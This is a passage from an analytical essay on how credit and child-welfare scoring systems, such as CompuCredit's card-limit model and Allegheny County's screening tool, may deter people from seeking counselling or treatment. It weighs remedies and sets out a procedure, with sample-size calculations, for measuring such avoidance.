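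Later studies found the pattern in more groups but did not settle its cause. Remster and Kramer (2018), in *Race, space, and surveillance*, used the same national survey and found that system avoidance is not specific to men of colour, although the original theory had supposed it was. Dwyer Emory and Sementilli (2025), in *Surveilling system exposure and parental institutional disengagement*, found that mothers who had dealt with child protective services were less involved with formal institutions, as were fathers at risk of action over unpaid child support. One parent's contact with the authorities mostly had no apparent effect on the other parent's involvement. Mothers were less involved after the father's recent conviction or imprisonment, but the researchers found no such link for fathers.

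A competing explanation is that people with a criminal record face more forms, confusing rules and embarrassment when they ask for help, and give up. Researchers call these obstacles administrative burdens. *Support Seeking, System Avoidance, and Citizenship* (Bryan, 2023) examined the use of public benefits after prison and, according to Denver et al. (2026), found evidence that these burdens affect people with criminal histories.

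Brayne's survey is better evidence of behaviour than the surveys of pilots and doctors because it recorded care that people went without, but it did not record why. A free clinic that asked for no identification could help to show the reason. If people with police records used it as often as everyone else but avoided free clinics that register their patients, fear of being on a clinic's records would be the likelier reason. If they avoided both, the cause would have to be something other than the clinic's records.

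## Deployed scoring systems that used records of counselling or care

The people Brayne studied had to guess which organisations shared their records, but official documents list the records used by two US scoring systems. One set credit limits for CompuCredit's customers, and the other helps a county in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate for child abuse or neglect. Critics have argued that the county's tool could drive families away from services, but neither the legal case against CompuCredit nor the county's evaluations measured whether anyone avoided help.

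### CompuCredit's credit limits

CompuCredit's scoring model applied to the Aspire Core card, which the company marketed to people with credit ratings somewhat below prime. It opened more than four million of these accounts. Its advertisements offered credit lines of up to $3,250, and the letter that came with the card told customers to use their credit "whenever and wherever you want". According to the FTC, CompuCredit then cut the limits of customers who used the card for cash advances or paid these types of business:

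- marriage counsellors
- personal counsellors
- direct marketing merchants
- tyre retreading and repair shops
- bars and nightclubs
- pool and billiard halls
- pawnshops
- massage parlours

The FTC did not state how much a single payment to a counsellor lowered a credit limit, or how many customers lost credit because of such a payment. If CompuCredit fitted the model to past defaults, the model may have used counselling as a sign of money trouble, which it was among Roll and Moulton's clients.

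New customers could use only half their credit line until the fourth month, and CompuCredit often cut the limit before then. Some cuts took the limit below what the customer already owed, and the company then charged an over-limit fee. Suppose a customer with a $1,000 limit owes $700, including $200 for marriage counselling. If CompuCredit cuts his limit to $600, he is $100 over it without buying anything else.

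The FTC accused CompuCredit of deceiving customers, not of using the wrong records. The company's advertisements promised credit without adequately disclosing that some uses of the card could reduce it. One version of the terms, from early 2005, reserved the right to change limits because of "behavior scoring", among other factors, but this was in the middle of a page of dense small print and did not tell customers that counselling counted.

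CompuCredit's general counsel defended the practice in a BusinessWeek article quoted by the blog Hitched (2008). He said that every use of a card involved a new decision to lend, and that such scoring models were "commonplace across the industry". If he was right, customers of other lenders may have faced similar penalties that no lawsuit revealed.

The company settled without admitting it had broken the law. It agreed to reverse fees, which the FTC estimated would credit more than $114 million to customers' accounts and give $3.7 million in cash to customers who owed less than their credit. It also agreed to pay a $2.4 million penalty to the FDIC, a US bank regulator. The refunds covered fees, so their size doesn't measure the harm from lower limits.

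Under the settlement, any advertisement that mentions a credit limit must disclose fees and other restrictions on the initial credit just as prominently, on the same page. The terms the FTC announced do not prohibit CompuCredit from counting payments to a counsellor in its scoring. Clear disclosure would end the deception, but it would also give customers a reason to avoid counsellors, as the written warning about insurance seems to have done in Victoria.

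### How customers could have reacted

Customers had little chance to react before June 2008, when the lawsuit told the public that marriage counselling could cost people credit.

A customer who learned this could pay the counsellor by cheque or with another card. According to the FTC, CompuCredit monitored purchases for the first 90 days, so the customer could also wait until then. For someone with money in the bank, H, the cost of hiding, was close to zero, so the theory predicts concealment rather than avoidance. But someone with no savings and only a subprime card may have had no other way to pay, and would then have had to choose between risking the penalty and going without help.

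CompuCredit could have looked for a reaction to the lawsuit by checking whether its customers' card payments to counsellors fell afterwards. But payments could also have fallen because customers switched to cash or cut back in the recession. Counsellors' appointment books would have been a better source, since they record visits however the client pays.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using its screening tool in August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether the county should investigate. According to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), state law requires the county to investigate all reports of abuse, which make up about a fifth of the total. Staff have discretion over the rest, which concern problems such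 as neglect, truancy and parents' substance use. The tool gives staff a score from 1 to 20 for each of these reports.

Allegheny County wanted more consistent decisions. An older version of its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes an analysis of decisions made before the tool existed. Staff had declined to investigate 27% of the highest-risk cases and had investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones.

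The score comes from records that the county already holds. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that the county's database contained more than 640 million records on about a million people, including their use of mental health services, drug and alcohol services and public benefits.

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes two versions of the tool. The first, in use until November 2018, used records of public benefits such as food stamps and cash welfare, behavioural health records covering mental health and addiction treatment, and records from child welfare, jail and juvenile probation. The second version dropped the benefits records and most of the behavioural health fields. It still includes whether each person named in a report has ever received a behavioural health service, and how many days have passed since the last one.

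The developers dropped these records because the county had changed how it recorded benefits and classified diagnoses, so current records no longer matched the ones used to build the model. The developers planned to restore more of the behavioural health fields after restructuring them.

The second version also took one piece of information about public assistance from birth records, which state whether Medicaid paid for the child's delivery. This is unlikely to deter anyone, because few women would give up Medicaid coverage for a birth to improve a score that might never matter.

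Allegheny County's current page, also called *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, does not identify the version now in use. Stanford University researchers who evaluated the tool dated its full implementation to October 2019, almost a year after the first version ended, and mentioned further updates as a complication. The records the tool uses today may therefore differ from those in the 2019 description.

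### What a treatment record does to the score

The second version is a weighted sum of 126 variables, which the developers' software selected from 451 candidates. It predicts whether a court will order a child's removal from home within two years. The developers offer the weights only on request, so a parent reading the list of variables cannot tell whether a record of therapy raises or lowers the score, or by how much.

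One of the variables marks people who have no behavioural health history, much like the reversed service record that Kleinberg and Raghavan's model requires. A parent who has never had treatment can keep that mark only by remaining untreated or by getting help that leaves no record with the county.

A parent who has already had treatment can't remove the record, so another course of therapy changes only the number of days since the last visit. If recent treatment raises the score, she has a reason to stop going. If the score depends only on whether she has ever had treatment, she can continue without raising her score, and the tool discourages treatment only among people who have never had any.

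The tool scores each child using records of parents, alleged perpetrators and other children named in the report, and staff see only the highest score. A mother who takes a troubled teenager to a county-funded therapist could therefore change the score for a report about his younger sister.

HRDAG (2023), a non-profit that analyses human rights data, audited the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The auditors argued that some of its predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families and leave them no recourse. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both organisations, adds that behavioural health data often reveal disabilities and that the tool has no way to amend past data.

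The list of variables partly supports the criticism that records affect scores permanently. Some counts of earlier child welfare reports cover only the previous 90 days to 18 months, but the variable for any earlier behavioural health service has no time limit. The number of days since the last service could reduce that variable's effect over time, but only if the model weights it that way.

### How the score affects the decision

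In the second version, the county investigates by default if a child scores above 17 and at least one child in the report is 16 or younger. A supervisor who disagrees must explain why in writing. About 24% of reports fall into this group. The tool recommends against investigating another 4%, which have low scores and no children under 12. For the remaining 72%, staff see the score and decide for themselves whether to investigate.

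Staff do not always follow the score, so a treatment record that raises it does not necessarily lead to an investigation. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites an analysis which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation, and that workers reduced this to 9%.

The record also has no effect unless someone reports the family. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will report her in the next few years and, if that happens, a 10% chance that a treatment record would change the decision to an investigation. Her estimate of p, the chance that the record will affect the decision, is then 0.5%. If she dreads an investigation as much as losing $100,000, her expected loss is $500, so she accepts treatment that is worth $1,500 to her.

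A parent with a previous report might put the first chance at 40%. Her expected loss is then $4,000, so she stays away. If parents reason like this, the tool will mainly deter those who have already dealt with the child welfare agency, many of whom may need treatment more than other parents do.

### Whether the records predict harm

Defenders of the tool can reply that these records help identify children in danger. But officials and a court decide on removals, and officials see more of families who use public services. A model trained on removals may therefore partly learn which families officials are watching.

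Vaithianathan and colleagues tested this by linking the scores to records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. Children in high-risk reports had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital visit for any injury, and 1.46 times the odds for an injury that suggested abuse. For cancer, which the score should not predict, the odds were 1.23 times as high, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.61.

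The score is clearly linked to injuries, so it carries information about harm. The cancer comparison is less reassuring than the researchers suggest, because the interval around the cancer estimate includes the estimate for abusive injuries. Among children who were not Black, high-risk reports predicted cancer, with 1.68 times the odds. Some of the link with injuries may therefore reflect how often families use the hospital, or their poverty. The test also covers the whole score, so it doesn't show how much the treatment records add.

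The developers trained the second version on reports from 2010 to 2014 and followed the children until July 2016, the month before the tool's launch. The families in those data had no score to react to, so avoidance could not have distorted the first two versions the way it distorted the lender's retrained model. Avoidance could distort a later version trained on newer records.

### Eubanks's argument and the county's reply

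Kleinberg and Raghavan recount Eubanks's argument that families might avoid food stamps and public housing if the tool counts past use against them. In January 2018, the county published a reply saying that her work contained "numerous inaccuracies". In her answer, Eubanks (2018) defended two of the disputed claims: that the tool targets poor families, and that a high score automatically triggers an investigation. Neither claim depends on whether families were already avoiding services.

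On the first point, Eubanks quoted Erin Dalton, who directed the county's data analysis office, as saying "We definitely oversample the poor." Dalton added that the data could still help protect children. On the second, Eubanks replied that an investigation is automatic if it goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. By her account, the county acknowledged that staff dismissed 30% of the cases in the highest-risk group.

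Eubanks also took the county's statement to mean that receiving public services raised the score for 55% of families. For the other 45%, it presumably lowered the score or made no difference. A family could not tell which group it was in, because the county had published the variables but, Eubanks says, refused to give her the weights. Some families would be wrong to avoid services even if they cared only about the score. Families might avoid them anyway if people who don't know the odds tend to expect the worst, as Erlei and colleagues suggest.

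Her main objection was that the tool's data covers only families who use public services. A parent with good private insurance can see a therapist without creating a county record, but a parent who relies on county-funded treatment can't. Suppose treatment is worth $1,500 to each of them and a private therapist would charge $2,000. The first parent's insurance pays, so she gets treatment and keeps a clean record. The second would have to pay the $2,000 herself to keep treatment off her record, which is more than it is worth to her. If she fears the score enough, she goes without treatment.

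The county stopped using benefits records in November 2018, so the argument about food stamps applies only to the first version. The argument about private help still applies to mental health and addiction treatment if the current version still counts that treatment.

### What the families knew

The county was more open about its tool than CompuCredit was about its model. It published methodology reports, an ethical review and a list of questions and answers, and it held public meetings. But it is unclear how much of this information reached the parents it scored.

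Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents about three public systems, including eight on the Allegheny tool. The county said it had sought community input at six meetings about the project. The participants named in the documents were county staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The families whose data the tool uses were not listed as participants, though some affected parents may have attended without anyone noting it.

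According to one document, presenters at the meetings explained that the tool used only data the county already collected and owned. This would not reassure a parent deciding whether to begin treatment, because the county would collect and own the record of that treatment too, though it might reassure people who worry about new surveillance.

Some parents learned of the tool only after it could have affected them. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* describes Lauren and Andrew Hackney, who have disabilities and were trying to regain custody of their daughter. They found out that the county used the tool after the county had filed a case against them. Parents who did not know about the tool could not have avoided services because of its score, but learning about it might influence them later, as well as others who hear their story.

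### What affected parents say

The closest evidence from parents comes from outside Allegheny County. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues held seven online workshops with 35 people, most of them in New York or California. Fourteen were parents who had been through the child welfare system, and many of the others worked in it. Of the 32 who answered a survey question, 19 disagreed that predictive models would lead to better outcomes and five agreed.

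Several participants described reasons to avoid help. One parent said using welfare to survive left her with a stigma, and that predictive models added to it. Another said this leads communities to "hide in their struggles" instead of asking for support. A child welfare worker said people constantly report the families who have more contact with public systems.

These statements are about what other people do, and the researchers did not ask participants whether they had avoided services themselves. The sample also leans towards critics of the system, since the researchers recruited 13 participants through an organisation for affected parents. Each workshop began with ten minutes on how predictive models work, so participants knew more about them than most parents would.

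Much of what the parents feared could happen without a predictive model. After one mother called a domestic violence hotline, the child welfare agency investigated her and removed her child. Another participant, who worked for a private child welfare agency, said that people can't ask for help without a report. In the United States, many professionals who help families, such as teachers, must report suspected neglect. A parent may therefore avoid a counsellor who might call the agency, whether or not a scoring system would later use the record.

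Even if a survey found that Allegheny parents avoided treatment, researchers could not attribute this to the county's scoring tool without knowing how many parents avoided treatment before 2016. The tool may have made parents more afraid to seek treatment, or most may have noticed no difference.

A score can also lead to an offer of help. Stapleton and colleagues mention Hello Baby, another Allegheny County programme, which uses a predictive model for prevention. If a high score brings support instead of an investigation, a record of seeking help could work in a family's favour. Some participants liked this idea, but others feared that the extra contact would bring more surveillance. Families who do not trust the agency may avoid a programme that would benefit them.

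### Why the evaluations could not detect avoidance

The Stanford team compared about 31,000 children reported in the 19 months before the tool began with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. They looked only at reports that staff could choose whether to investigate. For comparison, they used abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score.

After the tool was introduced, staff became 2 percentage points more likely to investigate a report. Low-risk children became less likely to face an investigation, and high-risk children much more likely. New reports within six months became less common overall but more common after the mandatory abuse investigations. Removals from home fell. Racial gaps narrowed, but the only one that changed by a statistically significant amount was the gap between Black and white children in how often the county opened a case.

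None of this shows whether parents stayed away from treatment. The evaluators studied children who had been reported to the county, so their data would not include a family that gave up counselling and was never reported.

Avoidance could make some of these results look better. If parents stop seeing professionals who must report neglect, the county will receive fewer new reports, even though the children are no safer. This probably doesn't explain the difference between the two groups, because parents in abuse cases had the same reason to stay away and new reports about them increased. But the comparison would miss any avoidance that was equally common in both groups.

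The evaluators also adjusted for each child's risk score. For the earlier reports, they calculated the score the tool would have given. If some parents stopped getting treatment after 2016, and treatment records raise the score, their children would score lower than children in equally troubled families had before. Children with the same score from the two periods would then no longer be alike.

Allegheny County could test for avoidance with the data it already has. Its database covers people who use public services whether or not anyone has reported them. Researchers could follow parents with an earlier child welfare report, who have most to fear from a high score, and compare their use of mental health treatment before and after August 2016 with that of similar parents in a neighbouring county. A larger fall in Allegheny County would suggest avoidance, although some of those parents might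 have gone to private therapists.

The change of version offers a second test. If the score had kept families off food stamps, enrolment among previously reported families should have recovered after the county stopped using benefits records in November 2018. A lack of recovery would not rule out earlier avoidance, though, because parents could react only once they had heard about the change.

The table summarises the evidence on the two systems.

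| System | Records of seeking help | Effect on the decision | Did people know? | Evidence of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompuCredit's Aspire Core card | Card payments to marriage and personal counsellors | Could lower the credit limit, sometimes below the balance | Almost certainly not before the lawsuit, since the small print mentioned only "behavior scoring" | None alleged in the lawsuit and none measured |
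| Allegheny tool, first version (2016–2018) | Mental health and addiction treatment, food stamps and cash welfare | Fed a score that could trigger an investigation; by Eubanks's reading, public services raised it for 55% of families | The list of variables was public, but the weights were not | Eubanks argued that it could happen; the evaluations did not measure it |
| Allegheny tool, second version (from late 2018) | Any earlier mental health or addiction treatment, and days since the last | Fed a score that led to an investigation by default if above 17; direction and size of the effect unpublished | The list was public, with weights on request; one couple learned of the tool only after their case began | Parents elsewhere described a similar fear; the evaluations did not measure it |

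## What the evidence implies for building and deploying predictors

A predictor deters people from seeking help only if all six conditions hold, so an institution can prevent the harm by removing any one of them. It can drop the record from the model, stop the record from reaching the model, reduce what people stand to lose, or convince them that the record does not count. The evidence supports some of these remedies better than others, and they all have drawbacks.

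### Dropping the record

FICO already ignores credit counselling, and a lender that ignored payments to counsellors would probably lose little accuracy. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with two inputs that predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a US criminal risk tool with access to 137. The paper also reports that FICO chose simple models over more complex ones that performed only slightly better. The loss could be larger for models that use raw transactions, because their developers hope to gain accuracy from this kind of detail.

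Dropping the record may not be enough, because other data can reveal what the developer removed. In the invented example of 1,000 borrowers, 100 of the 200 who had lost their jobs saw a counsellor. Suppose the lender deletes the payments to counsellors, but 80 of the 100 clients also paid for parking beside the counsellor's office, as did nine of the other 900 borrowers. A model fitted to the parking payments predicts that about 19% of the people who parked there will default, compared with 7% of everyone else. The model that used the counselling record predicted 20% for clients and 7% for everyone else, so clients who parked there are still penalised almost as much. When a model uses other data as a stand-in for a legally protected characteristic, such as race, legal scholars call it proxy discrimination.

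*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) argues that AI's ability to infer one fact from another weakens any privacy rule that restricts only certain types of data. But Engelmann and Nissenbaum reject the idea that AI can infer everything from everything. They argue that developers often force complicated concepts to fit data that barely represent them, and then exaggerate what the model has discovered. A developer therefore cannot know, without testing the model, whether deleting a record will stop it from inferring the same information.

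Developers can check whether the remaining inputs reveal a deleted record by training a second model to predict the record from them. This test is too strict for judging deterrence because it also flags inputs that seeking help did not cause. Missed loan payments, for example, predict counselling, but a borrower cannot erase them by avoiding a counsellor. He has a reason to stay away only if the visit itself leaves traces that lower his score, such as the parking payment or a credit card he closed on the counsellor's advice.

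A better test is to take the files of people who saw a counsellor, delete every record the visit added, and score the files again. If deleting the payment for parking at the counsellor's office lowers a client's predicted risk from 19% to 7%, the model still penalises the visit. The developer has to know which records to look for, and may need to ask counsellors and their clients.

A developer who finds such a proxy can leave the counselling record in the training data and then score everyone as if they had no record. During training, the model attributes the extra risk to the counselling record, so the parking payment gets no weight unless it predicts risk beyond what the record does. In the example, every borrower would get the same prediction, and the lender could no longer tell the riskier clients from the rest. The lender would also have to keep collecting the record it promised not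 to use. If the lender can observe the job losses that the record stands for, it can use those instead, which preserves accuracy without penalising anyone for getting help.

### Limiting who may use the record, and for how long

A ban on using counselling records in credit decisions reassures customers only if they trust the bank to obey it. Restricting the sharing of those records keeps them from reaching the bank's model. For example, a card network could replace the merchant codes for counsellors and clinics with a general code. The US evidence leans towards restricting sharing, since Miller and Tucker found more genetic testing under laws controlling redisclosure and no detectable effect of anti-discrimination laws, though their estimates are imprecise.

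A ban covers only the uses it names, and a lender can get around a consent requirement by refusing to consider applicants who won't share the record. A law that combined the two would protect people better than either alone, although in insurance it could still cause adverse selection.

People might still be afraid even under a combined law, because nobody can foresee every later use of the data. Tucker points out that digital data are cheap to store and hard to delete completely, so a record may outlast the person who created it. Her example is an app that photographs a parked car to help its owner find it; in ten years, health insurers might use people's parking habits to set premiums. Someone deciding today whether to see a counsellor would have to guess at uses that nobody has invented yet, by companies that have made them no promises.

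People may also object to the collection itself. Tucker cites her work with Alex Marthews on internet searches after the public learned that the US National Security Agency had collected search queries. People changed what they searched for, even on topics that were merely embarrassing and of no use for finding terrorists. Limiting how a bank uses counselling records would not reassure someone who doesn't want the bank to have them.

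Deleting records after a fixed time addresses both worries. Tucker and a colleague found that European limits on how long search engines could keep data did not appear to make the results worse, judging by how often users had to search again. A lender would probably lose little by deleting old records of payments to counsellors, since they become less predictive over time. Suppose the $3,000 loss that a borrower fears is spread evenly over five years. If the lender deletes the record after one year, the loss falls to $600. A borrower who expects to gain $300 from counselling would then go unless she thought the chance of the penalty was above 50%, compared with 10% before. But she cannot check that the lender has deleted the record.

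Hoffman has proposed extending US health privacy law to cover predictions as well as records. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the main such law, covers only healthcare providers, health plans, the clearinghouses that process their data and companies that work for them, so a data broker that predicts dementia from someone's shopping is free to sell the prediction. Hoffman would apply the rule to almost anyone who handles health information, as a Texas statute does, and define health information to include predictions. Companies would then need people's consent to pass on predictions about them, and would have to tell them on request who had received the predictions. People harmed by a breach could sue.

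Hoffman also wants Congress to extend the Americans with Disabilities Act to people whom others perceive as likely to develop an impairment. The act now protects people who have an impairment, have a record of one, or are regarded as having one. GINA already protects people from some decisions based on genetic predictions, and she sees no reason to treat other predictions of disease differently.

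These proposals would remove some reasons to avoid care. Hoffman's definition of health information includes payments for healthcare, so it might cover a bank that sees a card payment to a therapist, unless lawmakers exempted payment processing. But the proposals would not have helped CompuCredit's customers much if its model treated marriage counselling as a sign of divorce or money trouble, because neither is an impairment. Hoffman acknowledges that data brokers could still obtain much of the data they use, such as Facebook posts and loyalty card records.

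She would also have doctors counsel patients about the risks, including discrimination, before giving them a long-term prediction. The study in Victoria suggests that some patients would then refuse the prediction. That may be the right choice for them, but lawmakers should expect it if they adopt the counselling without the legal protections.

### Using the score only to offer help

An institution could keep the record and the score but promise to use them only to offer support. People who believed the promise would have no reason to hide that they sought help. Suppose a borrower expects to gain $300 from counselling, fears a $3,000 penalty if the lender breaks its promise, and hears that a high risk score now brings free debt advice worth $200. On average, she gains by going if she thinks the chance of a broken promise is below about 0.17 ($500 divided by $3,000). Without the offer, the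 threshold would be 0.1. The offer helps a little, but whether she goes depends mostly on how much she trusts the lender.

People are most likely to believe such a promise if the organisation offering help cannot punish them, such as a debt charity that scores its own clients and shares nothing with lenders. Families may find the promise harder to believe from Hello Baby, Allegheny County's prevention programme, because the same county investigates families. A legal penalty for breaking the promise should also help, as should examples of people who disclosed a problem and suffered no harm. Even a guarantee would not persuade everyone. When asked whether they would report symptoms if a procedure protected their careers, nearly half of the French pilots did not say yes.

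Some kinds of help do not require a prediction. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that reminders reduce missed court appointments, and a court can send them to every defendant without calculating risk. When help is too expensive to give to everyone, selecting people by risk score may still miss those it would help, because the score predicts who will do badly rather than who would benefit. One of their examples is a student who will probably drop out because he is moving to another city, and extra tuition would not change that.

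Rewarding high risk can also discourage people from looking after themselves. Wang and colleagues describe a US proposal to allocate donated kidneys using a prediction called Life Years from Transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get one, so people with kidney disease would have had less reason to protect their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal failed. Few patients would let their kidneys fail for a better place in the queue, but smaller sacrifices are more plausible. If a lender reduced debts only for customers with high risk scores, a borrower who had lowered his risk through counselling would miss out. The lender could avoid this by also offering help to anyone who asks.

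### Publishing the rule or keeping it secret

Companies and governments often say they must keep scoring rules secret because people would otherwise game them. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg argue that this danger is much smaller than companies and governments claim. People can rarely falsify the data directly, so they have to change the behaviour that the data record, and a complicated model makes it hard to know which change would help. Some of those changes make a person more deserving of a good score, or correct the model's mistakes.

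In Cofone and Strandburg's analysis, whether disclosure does harm depends on how closely the recorded feature is tied to what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can change it, and whether the change leads to wrong decisions. By these criteria, disclosing that a lender uses bill-payment records is unlikely to do harm, because the easiest way to get a good record is to pay bills on time. Disclosing that it uses counselling records is more likely to do harm, because counselling is only loosely tied to default, a borrower can avoid a record by not going, and the lender then underestimates the borrower's risk. Counselling is therefore one of the exceptions to their general case for disclosure.

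The rise in refusals after the written warning in Victoria shows that disclosure can do harm even when nobody is cheating. Cofone and Strandburg count gaming as socially undesirable only when it makes a feature less informative for the decision-maker. In the invented population of 1,000 borrowers, avoiding counselling strengthened its correlation with default but added 30 defaults. A regulator that checked only whether the correlation had weakened would miss those extra defaults.

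This is a poor argument for secrecy, however. A secret penalty of $3,000 each would keep all 400 clients in that population in counselling, but cost them $1.2 million in total. Secrets also get out, as CompuCredit's did, and people who hear only vague rumours may assume the worst. The lender does better to remove the penalty and then tell everyone, because the truth can then only reassure people, without the risk of driving them away from counselling.

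Cofone and Strandburg stress that institutions can disclose part of a rule. A lender could publish which records it never uses and the main factors that improve a score, while withholding the exact weights of features that are easy to fake. It could also make its model harder to game, for example with the manipulation-resistant training tested in Kenya. Cofone and Strandburg warn that institutions may exaggerate the threat of gaming to avoid scrutiny.

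### Explanations that do not mislead people

People refused a loan often want to know what to change, and a simplified explanation can lead them to make things worse. Suppose a lender's summary of its model implies that each payment to a counsellor adds $100 to a customer's borrowing costs. A client who expects to make 12 payments thinks he will save $1,200 by stopping, so he gives up counselling worth $1,000 to him. But the real model adds a flat $300 for any number of payments from one upwards, so he saves only $300 and ends up $700 worse off.

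*Strategic Learning with Local Explanations as Feedback* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025) models mathematically how people respond when they want a low prediction, such as a low expected accident cost that brings a cheap car insurance premium, but also want to spend little on getting it. The paper proves that when people act on a simplified version of the predictor, that version must not exaggerate what they would gain from any change that really lowers their prediction. Otherwise, some people will make a change that leaves them worse off than doing nothing.

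They propose instead that the institution recommend a specific change and state the exact prediction that would follow. The customer makes the change only if the saving is worth it. In the example, the lender would tell the client that his costs would be $300 lower if he made no payments to counsellors, and he would continue with counselling.

In a simulation with 100 people, 49% were worse off after acting on a simplified formula, but nobody was worse off after receiving a specific recommendation, even a randomly chosen one. In another simulation, Vo and colleagues trained the predictor and its recommendations together. The prediction error was about a sixtieth of what it was when everybody received the same recommendation, so protecting people from misleading explanations need not make a model less accurate.

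The guarantee covers only the losses that people take into account. A client who underestimates the value of counselling could still be persuaded to stop, and the proof leaves out harm to his family. People may also pass the advice on to friends whose circumstances are different. A lender should therefore never recommend giving up a beneficial action, even when that would lower the customer's risk score. If its system keeps producing such recommendations, the model is penalising people for seeking help.

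### Deciding without a prediction

Wang and colleagues argue that institutions should presume many predictive optimisation systems to be illegitimate. Predictive optimisation is their term for machine learning that predicts people's future outcomes and is then used to make decisions about them. They collected 387 reports, papers and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight closely, including the Allegheny tool, a credit model and a life insurance model.

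Against each they tested seven objections:

- A good prediction does not guarantee a good decision.
- The outcome in the data differs from the one people care about.
- The training data do not match the people whom the model will score.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Errors fall unevenly on different groups.
- People cannot effectively challenge the result.
- People change their behaviour in response to the score.

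"Against Predictive Optimization" finds at least partial evidence for every one of its objections to predictive systems in all eight of its case studies. It concludes that developers should have to show that a system is harmless before using it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards.

Their evidence on avoidance is weaker than this suggests. For the Allegheny tool, they rely on Eubanks's argument that parents who feel watched may withdraw from people who could support them, but nobody has measured whether parents do. Still, this gap supports their point about the burden of proof, since the county's own evaluations did not look for avoidance.

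Replacing a model with officials or simple rules might not end avoidance, since pilots and doctors also fear the judgement of medical examiners and licensing boards. Wang and colleagues suggest sorting people into a few broad categories that the public can understand and debate, as US authorities did when they gave early COVID-19 vaccines to older people and health workers. But the FAA's rule that some pilots must spend two years off mental health medication is also simple and public, and it penalises treatment more visibly than a model would.

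A partial lottery, another of their suggestions, weakens the incentive to hide help-seeking. Suppose a housing charity has 100 flats and 400 applicants who meet its minimum standard. If it draws names at random, each applicant has a 25% chance, whether or not they have seen a counsellor. A record of counselling matters only if it can push someone below the minimum. A lottery is unsuitable for some decisions, such as setting bail, and lenders would object that it ignores real differences in risk.

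Wang and colleagues accept that the case against prediction depends on how severe the consequences are, whether people can go elsewhere, and whether the institution is offering an opportunity or imposing a burden. The case is therefore strongest for child welfare investigations, which a family cannot escape by choosing another county office. It is weaker for credit card limits, since a customer can usually apply to another lender, although most of CompuCredit's subprime customers probably had few alternatives.

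### A procedure for measuring avoidance

Any institution that keeps help-seeking signals in its model can check whether people are avoiding help, provided it starts before launch.

1. List the beneficial actions among the inputs. For each input, the developer asks whether a person could improve their score by giving up something that is good for them. In CompuCredit's list, this would pick out marriage and personal counsellors, and perhaps tyre repair shops, since driving on a damaged tyre is dangerous. Rescoring files without the traces of each action, as with the parking payments, shows which ones the model penalises.
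2. Record how many people use each service before launch. The counts should cover at least a year, to allow for seasonal changes, and come from the providers as well as the institution's own data. If a bank sees fewer payments to counsellors but counsellors see as many clients as before, people are hiding their visits. If both numbers fall, some people are probably going without help. Counsellors can supply monthly totals by district, so nobody has to create a new file on individual clients.
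3. Stagger the launch. The institution divides its branches or districts into groups and chooses at random which group gets the model first.
4. Compare how uptake changes in the groups with and without the model, as Miller and Tucker did for states with and without a new law.
5. Decide before launch how large a fall would lead the institution to withdraw the record from the model.

Staggering the model's rollout by branch is better than staggering it by customer, because neighbours and colleagues talk. If word spreads to branches that do not yet use the model, people there may also stay away, and a comparison between branches will understate the effect. Beliefs can take years to form, so the institution should keep some branches without the model and repeat the comparison after any publicity.

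### How many people the comparison needs

Few people take most of these actions in a given year, so a small study will usually miss a real effect. Let *p₁* be the share of people who take the action without the model and *p₂* the share who take it with the model. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)².

The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If 2% of customers see a counsellor and the model reduces this to 1.5%, each group needs about 10,800 people. The table shows how quickly the required group size grows for rarer actions and smaller effects. The last row uses the share of people in Miller and Tucker's survey who had taken a genetic test for cancer risk.

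| Share who take the action without the model | To detect a fall of a half | To detect a fall of a quarter | To detect a fall of a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 per group | 900 per group | 6,000 per group |
| 2% | 2,300 | 10,800 | 73,100 |
| 0.54% | 8,700 | 40,500 | 275,000 |

These numbers hold only if people decide independently. Customers of one branch hear the same rumours and use the same counsellors, so 500 of them provide less information than 500 unrelated people. The standard correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of people per branch and ρ measures how alike they are. With 500 customers per branch and a ρ of only 0.005, the multiplier is about 3.5. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% then takes about 37,700 people, or 76 branches, per group.

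A second difficulty is that most customers will not know what the model uses. Suppose a tenth of them have heard that it penalises counselling, and half of those stay away. Overall uptake of counselling falls by only 5%, from 2% to 1.9%, and a study would need about 300,000 people in each group to detect the change reliably. A smaller study would probably find nothing, and the bank might wrongly conclude that its model was harmless when in fact few customers knew about the penalty.

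The bank can test whether its model deters customers from seeing a counsellor by truthfully telling a random group which records the model uses. If half of those who would have seen a counsellor then stay away, comparing 2,300 informed customers with 2,300 others is enough to detect the drop. The test measures what would happen if the news became public, which the bank cannot prevent. The notice could keep some people from getting help they need, but a bank that won't send it for that reason already has grounds to stop using counselling records.

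### When to withdraw the record

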